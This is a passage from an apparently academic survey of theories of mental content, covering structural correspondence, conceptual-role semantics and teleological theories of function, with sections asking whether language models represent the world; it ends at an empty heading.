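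That rules out the worst cases, but plenty of ambiguity remains. Take five villages spaced a kilometre apart along a road that runs north to south, and five vehicles, numbered 1 to 5, spaced evenly along a line in some space of brain states. We can pair vehicle 1 with the northernmost village, vehicle 2 with the next, and so on. Now reverse the pairing, so that the vehicle that stood for village *i* is replaced by vehicle 6 − *i*. The distance between any two vehicles in the new pairing is

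|(6 − *i*) − (6 − *j*)| = |*i* − *j*|

which is what it was before. Every distance is preserved, so nothing in the structure says which end is north.

The structure does narrow down the possible pairings. Of the 120 ways to pair five vehicles with five villages, only two preserve all the distances, and uneven spacing could eliminate one of those. But the same five vehicles would fit five rungs of a ladder or five minutes of an afternoon equally well, and uneven spacing would not solve that problem. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a version of this worry against Bertrand Russell in 1928.

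### Only exploited correspondences count

Most defenders of structural representation respond that a correspondence matters only if the system exploits it. Shea has worked out this idea in the most detail. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides the requirement into two parts.

The system's processing must be causally sensitive to the relation between the vehicles. A match between the shades of neurons and some relation among objects in the room would not affect processing, because nothing in the brain responds to those shades. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. This layout is a common example of structural representation, but Maley reports Marc Artiga's point that it might just be a by-product of saving energy as the brain develops, with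 no effect on later processing.

The correspondence must also help explain why the system succeeds. Distances between states of a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a far-off galaxy, and the brain might be sensitive to the distances between its own states, but the match with the asteroids wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies. By contrast, in several models of route planning, the place-cell network runs while the animal is not moving and uses the links between cells to find a short path to a goal. If the links didn't match the layout of the place, the path would be wrong.

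This helps with the village example, but how much depends on how the animal uses its five vehicles. If it uses their order to decide whether to walk north or south, only one of the two pairings explains why it arrives. If it uses them only to judge how long a walk will take, both pairings explain its success equally well, and the correspondence alone still does not determine the content.

### Language models and the world

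Structural correspondence appeals to those who think that language models represent more than words. A model trained only on text has no perceptual contact with coconuts or colours. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model is like a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages without learning what any of them is about. But the model's internal states might still be arranged like the things people write about, and several studies have found that they are. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that activations for colour words were arranged somewhat like the colours in a standard colour space. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark decoded the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's activations.

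Williams thinks these findings do not yet show that a model represents the world. Patterns of word use partly mirror the world, since people use "navy" and "turquoise" in ways that reflect how the colours look. So a model might exploit a correspondence between its states and the statistics of colour words, and match the colours themselves only as a side effect.

Williams has some evidence that models are sensitive to relations between their states. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a model answering "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital added a particular vector to its activations partway through. When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to push the output towards those countries' capitals, although it had no effect in 37 percent of cases. This shows that a certain direction affects the model's output. Williams says it is more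 speculative that the model gets that direction by comparing the states for, say, "France" and "Paris".

Whether the correspondence explains the model's success depends on what we count as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but the news has barely spread. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Pre-training rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true, while fine-tuning on human ratings can reward an answer because it is true, so he concludes that a fine-tuned model has a task that involves the facts. A model with only pre-training might still use the structure of the world to predict text, for example by working out the true answer and then adjusting it to sound like a writer who is bad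 at geography.

Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two explanations. People probably mention Australia alongside Sydney more often than alongside Canberra, so the structure of the text differs in places from the structure of the world. A researcher could shift a layer's activations towards one structure and then towards the other, and see which shift improves the model's performance more. Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They pushed activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at identifying each city's country. But they didn't test the rival structure, and although the models had only been pre-trained, they scored them on whether their answers were true. Williams concludes that a text-only model could in principle represent the world in this way, but that nobody has yet shown that one does.

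### Do models converge on reality?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. To test it, researchers give pictures to an image model and their captions to a language model, then check whether the same items are close neighbours in both. They can also compare all the similarities between items at once using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that works rather like a correlation. Huh and colleagues found that the match between models improved as the models became more capable.

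Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a model's size alone can inflate such scores. When a model has many units compared with the number of test items, CKA shows some similarity even between unrelated sets of activations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match well by luck. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the captions many times, repeated the whole search each time, and counted only agreement above the scores of nearly all the shuffled versions.

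After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between agreement about each item's ten nearest neighbours and the language model's ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are close together, but perhaps not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and consider it a refinement of the Platonic one.

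The correction may be too harsh. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lost trend to correcting a best match over layers, because the score that shuffled captions can reach also rises with certain properties of the larger models. In one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the trend kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge on an overall arrangement.

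Even complete convergence would not establish what the models represent. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that measures of alignment inherit Fodor's disjunction problem. These measures show that two systems organise their inputs in similar ways, but not why a given state represents one thing rather than another, or when it is in error. For example, if one model places the five villages at positions 1 to 5 along a line and another places them at 5 to 1, all the distances agree and CKA gives a perfect score. Ignoring the reversal is sensible for comparing models, since later weights can compensate for it, but it means that we cannot learn from the score what either end of the line stands for.

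Agreement between image models and language models doesn't settle Williams's question either. If word statistics mirror the structure of visible things, a language model that uses only those statistics will still resemble an image model. Landau and Keren recommend asking instead what the shared structure does inside each model and how it contributes to success or failure at a particular task.

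## What a state does: functional-role semantics

Functional-role semantics, also called conceptual-role or inferential-role semantics, is the view that a state's content comes from what the system does with it. We could know everything the state correlates with and still not know how the system uses it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, all versions of the theory share the idea that an item's meaning lies in its use, not in its material or in whatever happens to accompany it.

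### From use to role

The theory grew out of Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. In the 1950s the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave this idea more structure by comparing language to a game. A speaker can move from seeing a red thing to saying "this is red", from one sentence to another that follows from it, or from "I shall now raise my hand" to raising it. For Sellars, to say that the German word *rot* means red is to say that it plays the role in German that "red" plays in English.

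Gilbert Harman applied the idea to thought. In a 1987 paper, which the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics* reproduces in part, he distinguishes using symbols to calculate from using them to communicate. Someone adding up a column of figures isn't telling anybody anything, even herself. Harman thinks content comes from using concepts in calculation, by which he means any kind of figuring out. He also thinks roles belong to concepts and not to whole thoughts. The thought that you have bathed in Coca-Cola has no regular role in your mental life, but it has content because the concepts in it have regular roles.

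Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, gives the theory its best-known defence, although he calls it more a framework than a finished theory. To find a state's conceptual role, we start with all its causes and effects, then leave out those that have no bearing on reasoning or decisions. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes their effects on human dinners but not the amusement they may give to penguins. Happy thoughts might strengthen the immune system, but Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, does not count this effect as part of their content. He does count what a thought would do in circumstances that never arise.

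One attraction of the theory is that it explains why many terms seem impossible to define one at a time. Students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by using them to solve problems. Block thinks the theory also explains why a modern scientist has to learn some eighteenth-century chemistry to understand what believers in phlogiston meant by "principle", since no modern term has a similar role.

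### "And"

The clearest cases are logical words. Suppose a thinker combines two thoughts *P* and *Q* into a third, *P* ∗ *Q*. On Harman's account, ∗ means "and" if the thinker's reasoning follows two rules:

- from *P* and *Q* together, infer *P* ∗ *Q*
- from *P* ∗ *Q*, infer *P*, and likewise infer *Q*

A naturalistic theory has to explain what it is to follow these rules without mentioning what ∗ means. Harman does this partly in terms of dispositions. If the thinker accepts *P* and *Q* and considers whether *P* ∗ *Q*, she is strongly disposed to accept *P* ∗ *Q*, unless she gives up *P* or *Q* instead. Harman says that other factors can override this disposition, and that it is necessary for following the rules but may not be sufficient.

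If we assume that the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, they also settle when *P* ∗ *Q* is true. The first rule requires it to be true when *P* and *Q* are both true. The second requires it to be false when either is false, since otherwise we could infer a falsehood from a truth. Together, these conditions give the complete truth table for "and". A symbol for "or" would have a different role, because we could infer *P* ∗ *Q* from *P* alone, but could not infer *P* from *P* ∗ *Q*.

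The negation of *P* must be inconsistent with *P*, but so are many other thoughts. "The ball is green all over" is inconsistent with "the ball is red all over" but is not its negation. Harman therefore adds that anything obviously inconsistent with *P* must imply *P*'s negation, and anything obviously inconsistent with that negation must imply *P*.

### "Cat"

Concepts of animals are harder to explain this way. Block imagines an internal language, which he writes in capitals, containing the sentence FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if … then" because of what the system does with it. When the system adds FELIX IS A CAT, it tends to add FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. When it adds FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to add FELIX IS NOT A CAT. If it needs to know whether Felix is an animal, it starts to look for FELIX IS A CAT. All this could happen even if CAT meant *dog*.

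If the role of CAT consists of the inferences that anyone with the concept must accept, such as the one to ANIMAL, then it doesn't distinguish CAT from DOG, which, as Block points out, supports the same inferences. Adding that nothing is both a cat and a dog doesn't distinguish them either. Suppose a stranger has two symbols in their head, X and Y, each of which leads to ANIMAL and excludes the other. We could swap X and Y without changing anything in this description, just as we could reverse the row of vehicles that stood for villages.

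To tell the two apart, we need to include purring, chasing mice and what cats look like. But people differ over such things. In Block's example, you would infer DANGEROUS from TIGER and he would not. It is unclear whether the two of you have different concepts of a tiger, or the same concept and different beliefs about tigers.

### How far roles reach

A role that involves the look of cats might include the cats themselves or only their effects on the eye. The usual test case is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different chemical from H₂O that looks and tastes the same. Someone on Earth and her double on Twin Earth both think "water puts out fires". Everything inside their heads works the same way, but the first is thinking about H₂O and the second about XYZ.

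Block responds with a two-factor theory. The internal factor, which he calls narrow meaning, is a thought's role within the thinker's body, and the two thinkers share it. The external factor is what the thought refers to and what would make it true, and here they differ. Conversely, "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same external factor but different roles. Block thinks psychology needs narrow meaning because it explains why people act alike, as both women would if their trousers caught fire and they jumped into the nearest pool.

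Fodor accused Block of a fallacy of subtraction, that of assuming that content without its relation to the world is still content. Block replied that this is a quarrel over words, since he only needs narrow meaning to be an aspect of meaning or something that helps to determine it. His reply seems right as a defence of his psychology. But a state with only narrow meaning could not be true or false of anything outside the head, so narrow meaning cannot by itself make a state a representation of the world.

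Harman prefers a single factor. His roles, which Block calls "long-armed", include relations to things in the world, even past and future ones. For example, a concept is the concept of red partly because of its role in the perception of red objects. Block tests this with an astronaut from Earth who splashes down in a sea of XYZ and radios home that she is surrounded by water. Harman agrees that her message is false, although she is now seeing and swimming in XYZ. He therefore says that the role of her word "water" involves the substance she refers to in normal contexts. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, and Harman explains this by including the role that "elm" plays in the minds of experts.

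Block suspects that Harman is rebuilding a theory of reference piece by piece. If we divide Harman's long-armed roles at the skin, we get Block's two factors, and the disagreement is largely about whether the inner part should have its own name. Harman's treatment of the astronaut also relies on the phrase "the substance she normally refers to", which already uses the notion of reference, so a naturalistic version would need another way to pick out the substance.

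### What would make a thought true

Fodor objected that a computer-inspired version of the theory confuses words with the things they stand for. If the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" were an instruction to look for a certain sentence in a book in the New York Public Library, the question would be about that sentence, not about Napoleon. Dretske made a similar complaint using the analogy of an ice-cream machine. However fast you turn the crank, you won't get ice cream unless you put in cream, which stands for the relation between internal states and external situations.

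Block answers that a two-factor theory includes both conceptual role and the relation to the world that Dretske demands. This works, but the theory must then get its account of truth from something other than conceptual role. If the external factor is a causal theory of reference, the two-factor theory also faces the disjunction problem. Joan's "cat" state may lead her to expect purring, but unless that role helps determine what the state refers to, we still can't say whether she was wrong about the fox.

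The connection between the two factors is also a problem. Fodor and Ernie Lepore asked in 1992 why there could not be a sentence with the inferential role of "water is greenish" that is true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replied in 1998 that everyone who believes in inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they think meaning consists of both. His reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the question.

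In his 1986 paper, Block gives a more substantial answer. He argues that a word's role determines *how* its reference gets fixed, though not what it refers to. Suppose that Moses did nothing the Bible describes, but was an Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about himself. Most people would say that Moses existed but the stories are false. Block takes this as a fact about the role of names in our thinking, and thinks it shows that a name refers to whoever is at the appropriate end of a causal chain, even if the descriptions we associate with the name are false. The argument is persuasive for people, who can consider such stories. It is hard to see how to extend it to a rat's place cells, which play no part in judgements about hypothetical cases. Block says he would settle for a theory of human meaning alone.

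### Which dispositions are mistakes?

People sometimes mistake coyotes for dogs. If the role of DOG includes everything a person is disposed to do with the concept, then it includes applying it to coyotes, and doing so no longer counts as an error. The crude causal theory has the same problem with errors in perception, but functional-role semantics also has it with errors in reasoning. Many people expect a coin to land tails after a run of heads, and Block leaves open whether such fallacies belong to conceptual roles.

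Saul Kripke gave the problem its sharpest form. As Block presents it, someone says that 57 + 65 = 5, and her answer fits two interpretations. She may mean addition and have made a mistake, since the sum is 122. Or she may mean by "+" a function that matches addition everywhere else but gives 5 for these two numbers, in which case she is right.

A natural reply is that someone who means addition would correct herself if she checked. But her dispositions to check might be faulty too, and Block reports that some philosophers think two people could share all of these dispositions and still mean different functions. Another reply is to idealise, as physicists do when they describe free fall without friction. However, a physicist can identify friction without deciding how fast the object ought to fall. To decide which of a person's dispositions count as interference, we seem to need to know what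 she means, which was also the problem with the appeal to good conditions for seeing cats.

Robert Brandom concludes that content depends on the inferences people *ought* to make, not on those they are disposed to make. Hlobil (2022), in *Teleo-Inferentialism*, explains that for Brandom these norms are social. Members of a community treat one another as committed to some claims and entitled to others. If you say that Felix is a cat, other people will hold you to the claim that he is an animal even if you aren't inclined to infer it, so you can be wrong about what follows from your own words.

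Hlobil objects that Brandom never explains these norms in terms a naturalist could accept, since Brandom says that it is "norms all the way down". Brandom's account also has trouble covering rats, which do not hold one another to their commitments. Hlobil keeps Brandom's inferential roles but derives the norms from the proper functioning of our innate capacities. "Function" here has its teleosemantic sense, in which a stopped heart still has the function of pumping, and does not mean "functional role". If Hlobil is right, a theory of functional roles needs a theory of teleosemantic functions to account for error.

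### Holism

The tiger example leads to the most discussed objection. If there is no principled way to say which of a concept's connections count toward its content, it seems that they all must. The result is holism, the view that the content of each thought depends on every other thought the person has. No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so no two would have thoughts with the same content, and learning something new would change the content of all a person's thoughts. Psychologists could not even say that people who want water and believe there is some in the kitchen tend to go there, because no two people would have the same want or belief. Fodor and Lepore regarded this as a reason to reject the theory.

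Some defenders accept holism. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport takes the meaning of an expression to be its role in the complete system of expressions. Others try to single out the connections that determine meaning. The traditional candidates are analytic inferences, which are correct because of meaning alone, like the one from "bachelor" to "male". W. V. Quine argued that there is no scientifically respectable way to distinguish these from inferences that rest on our beliefs about the world, and many philosophers agree. Christopher Peacocke appeals instead to inferences that thinkers find compelling without further reason, and Paul Horwich appeals to the basic regularities in a word's use that explain the rest of its use.

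Block argues that analyticity does not divide holists from their opponents. If helping to fix a meaning is enough to make an inference analytic, then holists need the notion too, because they think all inferences help fix meanings. If it is not enough, neither side needs the notion. This removes one obstacle to privileged connections, but somebody still has to identify them. The two rules for "and" are good candidates because they explain most of how people use the word, but nobody has produced a comparable pair for "cat".

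Fodor and Lepore also argued that the holistic role of a phrase isn't determined by the roles of its parts. We can understand new combinations of words because the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts. But someone may infer "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake" but not from "this is rattling" or "this is a snake" alone. If every inference counts toward meaning, she could not have worked out the phrase's role from its parts. Those who believe in privileged connections can reply that this inference reflects what she knows about rattlesnakes, not what the phrase means.

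### Similar instead of the same

The remaining reply is that people do not need to share contents exactly. Block suggests replacing "same meaning" with degrees of similarity along many dimensions, much as decision theorists replaced "believes" and "doesn't believe" with degrees of belief. Two people's concepts of a tiger could then be similar enough for psychology, even if only one of the concepts leads to DANGEROUS.

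Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity cannot replace identity. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true if Nixon is only in a coma. An imitation diamond is similar to a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond may have no interest in an imitation. A landscape with a tiger in it may look very like one without. Any two things are similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which respect that is.

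These examples are less damaging than they seem. On a two-factor theory, the external factor can assign "dead" exactly the property of being dead, and similarity matters only when we compare the internal roles of two people's concepts. The diamond example involves two concepts in one person's head, which a single system can keep fully distinct. A defender of similarity still needs to explain how to measure it between people.

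### Laakso and Cottrell's networks

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a state in a neural network depends on its position in activation space, so that states close together have similar contents. Fodor and Lepore asked how anyone could compare positions in the spaces of two different networks. If one has three hidden units and the other has ten, their spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

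In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) compared networks by the distances between their activation patterns rather than by the patterns' positions. They gave the same *m* inputs to two networks and measured the distance between every pair of activation patterns within each. The correlation between the two resulting lists of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances measures how similar the arrangements are. The networks can have different numbers of units, and rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging one arrangement does not change the correlation.

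Their networks learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, Laakso and Cottrell encoded the samples in different ways. The "real" encoding gave the intensity of light at various wavelengths. The "sequential" encoding gave only a sample's number in a list ordered by colour, with one input unit for each of its three digits. In their second experiment, they also varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. The others gave these results:

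| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units, all with the real encoding | 0.934 |
| Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units, all with the sequential encoding | 0.934 |
| Hidden layer and its own inputs, real encoding | 0.232 |
| Hidden layer and its own inputs, sequential encoding | 0.333 |
| Real-encoding networks and sequential-encoding networks | about 0.3 |

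So networks of different sizes arranged the colours in nearly the same way, and they did not just copy the arrangement of their inputs. The evidence about different senses is weaker. In a first experiment, where every network had three hidden units, correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8 for three of the four encodings. But the inputs for two of those three encodings were already almost perfectly correlated with each other, and the inputs for the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Networks with the sequential encoding matched the others less well, and in the second experiment the match fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training was the most likely reason.

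Churchland called the work a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore reply that he has confused two kinds of space. In a space for representing faces, one dimension might be the width of the nose, so a face's position along it represents how wide its nose is, whereas in a space of activations, each dimension is just the activity of one unit. A good way to match activation patterns across brains would not, without further argument, show that matching patterns have the same content.

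They are right that the argument is missing. Laakso and Cottrell assume, as Churchland does, that distances capture content, and then show how to compare them. Distance is also a poor substitute for role. In the earlier example of singular and plural nouns, patterns that were far apart had the same effect on a later unit, while closer ones had different effects. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly argue that representational similarity analysis, a widely used method that also compares arrangements, can lead researchers to false conclusions about the mechanisms inside complex systems.

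The networks were also an easy case because they all learned to apply the same five labels to the same samples, whereas holism is a worry because people disagree. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people with similar concepts of Nebraska, except that one has views about its distance from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Laakso and Cottrell showed that we can measure similarity between systems that share no units, which Fodor and Lepore had doubted, but they did not show how much two people can disagree and still have similar concepts.

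### Language models

Functional-role semantics is now used in the debate over language models. Bender and Koller concluded that systems trained only on text lack meaning, because their imagined octopus could not pick out a coconut if it met one. Piantadosi and Hill reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that this assumes meaning depends on reference. Postage stamps, they point out, could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill argue that what makes something our concept of a stamp is its connections with paying, letters and delivery. On their view, the connection with paying explains why people knew at once, when credit cards appeared, that they could buy stamps with them.

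The example shows that the connections matter, but it doesn't show that reference is irrelevant, because on a causal theory a concept can refer to things its owner has never considered. Piantadosi and Hill's considered position is more moderate. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts but not others, and claim only that language models have some important aspects of meaning.

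Piantadosi and Hill think a model could learn conceptual roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as we can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Whether a given model has succeeded depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and they say we can't tell how those states relate from the model's architecture, its data or what its designers trained it to do. Similarly, Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer from the fact that a model learned by predicting words that predicting words is all it does.

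Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns the geometry of models' states, such as distances between words that match people's judgements of similarity. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual-role theories have traditionally required more, including sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from what. A model may well place "hot" and "cold" close together because they occur in similar sentences, but that closeness doesn't capture the fact that calling something hot rules out its being cold. Experiments that change a model's states provide better evidence. Millière and Buckner cite work in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so that information had a causal role, although a grammatical one.

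Harman explained the inferential role of "and" in terms of what a thinker *accepts*, which is hard to apply to a model with only pre-training. Such a model will continue an argument in the way it began, whether careful or muddled, since both kinds occur in its data. It is not obvious which of these tendencies, if any, amounts to accepting a conclusion. Fine-tuning towards correct answers makes one set of tendencies dominant, so the case for inferential roles is stronger for fine-tuned models.

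*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects this approach. It grants that conceptual-role semantics applies most naturally to logical words, but maintains that even "and" means nothing when a model produces it. Its main argument is that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that models lack such intentions. This argument bears more directly on the sentences a model produces than on its internal states, since a rat's place cells may represent its location even though the rat intends nothing by their firing.

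The other main doubt is whether a functional role that doesn't involve perception or action is enough to give a state its content. The answer probably varies from concept to concept. Harman thought that concepts of colour depend heavily on perception, that inference matters more for shape and number, and that the concept *because* may not depend on perception at all. On his view, a model trained only on text could come much closer to our concept of *because* than to that of *red*. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, reports that Anders Søgaard makes a similar distinction. Søgaard thinks that models can acquire inferential meaning, and in principle reference too, but that pointing at things remains crucial to understanding language.

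*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Many newer models also take in images and operate software, which gives their states some of the links that Harman required. Piantadosi and Hill expected such additions to enrich the models' concepts, not to create meaning where there had been none. They compared this to the discovery that water is H₂O, which added to a concept people already had.

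## What a state is for: theories of biological function

Teleosemantics explains why it is a mistake for a prey detector to fire at a drifting seed by adding a fact about what the detector is for. If it is there to help the animal catch insects, then firing at a seed is a failure. The information the detector carries and its role in the animal's behaviour don't make the firing a mistake. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, derives the possibility of misrepresentation from the possibility that a particular item fails to perform its function.

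This requires a notion of function that allows a thing to have a function it doesn't perform. The cause of the failure can be external, as when a healthy heart has too little blood to pump, or it can be in the thing itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, internal damage prevents Joe's pineal gland from secreting melatonin, but secreting melatonin is still its function. Otherwise we would have no reason to call the gland impaired rather than merely unusual.

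Most philosophers who call such functions normative mean only that malfunction is possible. A tick's mouthparts have the function of piercing skin, but it doesn't follow that ticks ought to bite us. These functions also can't come from a designer's intentions, as a trackpad's function does, because intentions are themselves representations.

### Selected effects

In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that Z is a function of X if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound. Christopher Boorse objected that this definition counts some effects as functions when they are not. In his example, a scientist notices a leak in a hose of chlorine, but breathes in the gas and passes out before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its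 function.

Karen Neander in 1983 and Millikan in 1984 narrowed the "because" to a history of selection. This also removes the air of paradox in explaining stripes by one of their effects, as biologists do when they say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. The philosopher Justin Garson argues that the explanation refers to the stripes of earlier zebras, which deterred flies in the past. Suppose there was once one striped zebra for every hundred plain ones, and the striped ones left 5 percent more offspring because flies bit them less. If offspring take after their parents, the ratio of striped to plain zebras after *n* generations is 0.01 × 1.05ⁿ, which passes 1 in the 95th generation. Stripes are common now partly because they deterred flies in earlier generations.

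Neander's definition, published in 1991, has become the standard one. An item X in an organism O has the function of doing Z if:

- items of the same type as X did Z in O's ancestors
- by doing Z, they contributed to those ancestors' inclusive fitness, meaning their success in passing on genes, including through relatives they helped
- this contribution caused natural selection to favour the genes that produce items of that type

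The first clause is about a type, so a particular heart can have the function of pumping even if it has never pumped. The second excludes effects that made no difference to fitness, such as the heart's thump. The third requires that the benefit explain why the genes spread or survived. If every ancestor had the trait and no heritable alternative ever arose, the trait might have been useful, but there would have been no variation for selection to act on. Buller thinks Neander and Millikan intend this fuller claim when they say that a function is what a trait was selected for.

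Malfunction is now easy to explain. A heart that cannot pump can still be for pumping, because its function depends on its ancestry, not its present condition. Garson compares having a function to being somebody's sibling, which no injury can change.

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) offers her version as a theoretical definition, like "water is H₂O". It is meant to identify what functions are, whatever people have in mind when they use the word. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, disagrees and defends the theory partly as an analysis of biologists' concept of function. The difference affects how much weight imaginary cases carry, because they are better evidence about a concept than about what something is.

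### Functions that change and functions that are new

Selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but penguins' flippers are not for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed in the 1990s that only recent selection determines a trait's function. Selection can continue to maintain a trait after every member of a species has it, by removing harmful mutations as they arise. On Peter Schwartz's account, if these mutations stop for a while, the trait keeps its function as long as it is still useful.

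Even recent selection works over generations, so it seems to leave out most of what animals learn. In the 1980s, Papineau and Dretske both responded by allowing learning to confer functions too. Suppose a rat gets food whenever it presses a lever after a light comes on. The light causes some internal state in the rat, and conditioning connects that state to pressing the lever because pressing at those times brought food. The state thus acquires a function within the rat's lifetime. As with selection, a past benefit explains why the connection exists.

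Millikan has a different account of how new things get functions. An octopus changes its skin pattern to match the sea floor, and the result may be a pattern that no octopus has had before. The mechanism that makes the patterns has what Millikan calls a direct proper function, because selection favoured such mechanisms for producing camouflage. The pattern has a derived proper function, which it gets from the mechanism. Relative to where the octopus is now, the pattern also has an adapted function, which is to hide the animal against this particular patch of weed.

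Derived functions allow for malfunction too. If the mechanism produces brown speckles over green weed, the speckles are still supposed to hide the octopus, although they can't. Millikan explains that a producing device sometimes has to work in conditions that are not normal for it, and then its products may be unable to do what they are for. Learned states can also have derived functions. If selection favoured a mechanism for learning to recognise faces, the state it builds when you meet a new colleague has the function of recognising her, even though none of your ancestors ever saw her.

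### Retention without reproduction

Garson thinks this detour is unnecessary. He sees no good reason to restrict selection to things that reproduce. Neurons in the hippocampus have no offspring, but some last longer than others because of their shape or their connections. If one group of neurons outlasts another because of something it does, he thinks that activity is its function. Likewise, if an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and the piercing cry becomes a habit for that reason, the habit has the function of attracting him. Garson defines a trait's function as any activity that caused its "differential reproduction" or its "differential retention" in a population. The striped zebras became common by reproducing, whereas a type of neuron can become more common just because other types disappear.

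His main argument is that the usual reasons for accepting the selected-effect theory apply equally here. A past effect explains why the thing still exists, and the thing keeps that history even if it can no longer produce the effect.

The best-known objection concerns rocks on a beach. Hard rocks last longer than soft ones because they are hard. But hardness has no function in a rock, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson first replied that selection happens only in populations, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that one rock's erosion doesn't affect how long another lasts. Neander pointed out that rocks in a heap grind each other down. Garson then required each member of a population to interact with many others, not just its neighbours. In response, Peter Schulte described rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, and Brandon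 Conley described rocks in a tumbling machine.

Schulte also suggested a solution, requiring members of a population to compete. When a fast mouse beats a slow one to a food pellet, the same act benefits the fast mouse and harms the slow one. A hard rock gains nothing by grinding a soft one, and even wears down a little itself. Garson accepts the insight but thinks the definition is too broad, because an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms the others without competing with them. He also wants to include cooperation. On his current definition, a population consists of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because each one's use of some common resource affects the others' ability to use it.

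This excludes the rocks, but some learning may be harder to include. Neurons that depend on a limited supply of some growth factor clearly share a resource. It is less obvious what an infant's two cries share, unless we say that they compete for occasions on which to be used. (Whether training an artificial network meets a condition like this is a question for later.)

Pierrick Bourrat asks why Garson should choose this interaction-based notion of a population when biologists also use others, as when they speak of the wolves of Idaho, which need not interact. Garson replies that state borders, unlike interactions, depend on human decisions, and functions can't depend on such decisions if they are to explain representation. Bourrat would also accept that rocks have functions and treat them as an uninteresting case. That would be a serious problem for teleosemantics, which relies on functions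 to distinguish failures from mere changes.

Conley would instead deal with the rocks by restricting direct functions to things that reproduce. Synapses could still have functions derived from the mechanisms that prune them. Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson concedes Millikan's derived functions might account for these cases. Garson responds that requiring reproduction doesn't exclude odd cases either. Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural selection, yet a crystal that fails to split has not malfunctioned. Garson hopes his condition on populations will help with such cases too, but it may not exclude the clay, since crystals growing in the same water could draw on the same dissolved minerals.

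The choice between derived functions and retention matters most when learning goes wrong. Harriet Fagerberg objects that Garson's theory gives some traits conflicting functions. Evolution may have shaped the brain's reward system to pursue food and sex, while an addict's experience has shaped it to pursue cocaine instead. Garson accepts the conflict and finds it illuminating. He adds that the traditional theory also allows conflicts, because selection can favour a trait in individuals and oppose it in groups. But if functions come only from the learning mechanism, we can say more simply that the mechanism has produced something it was not supposed to. A teleosemantic theory that counts both sources of function must specify which one determines when a learned state is in error.

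### Functions without selection

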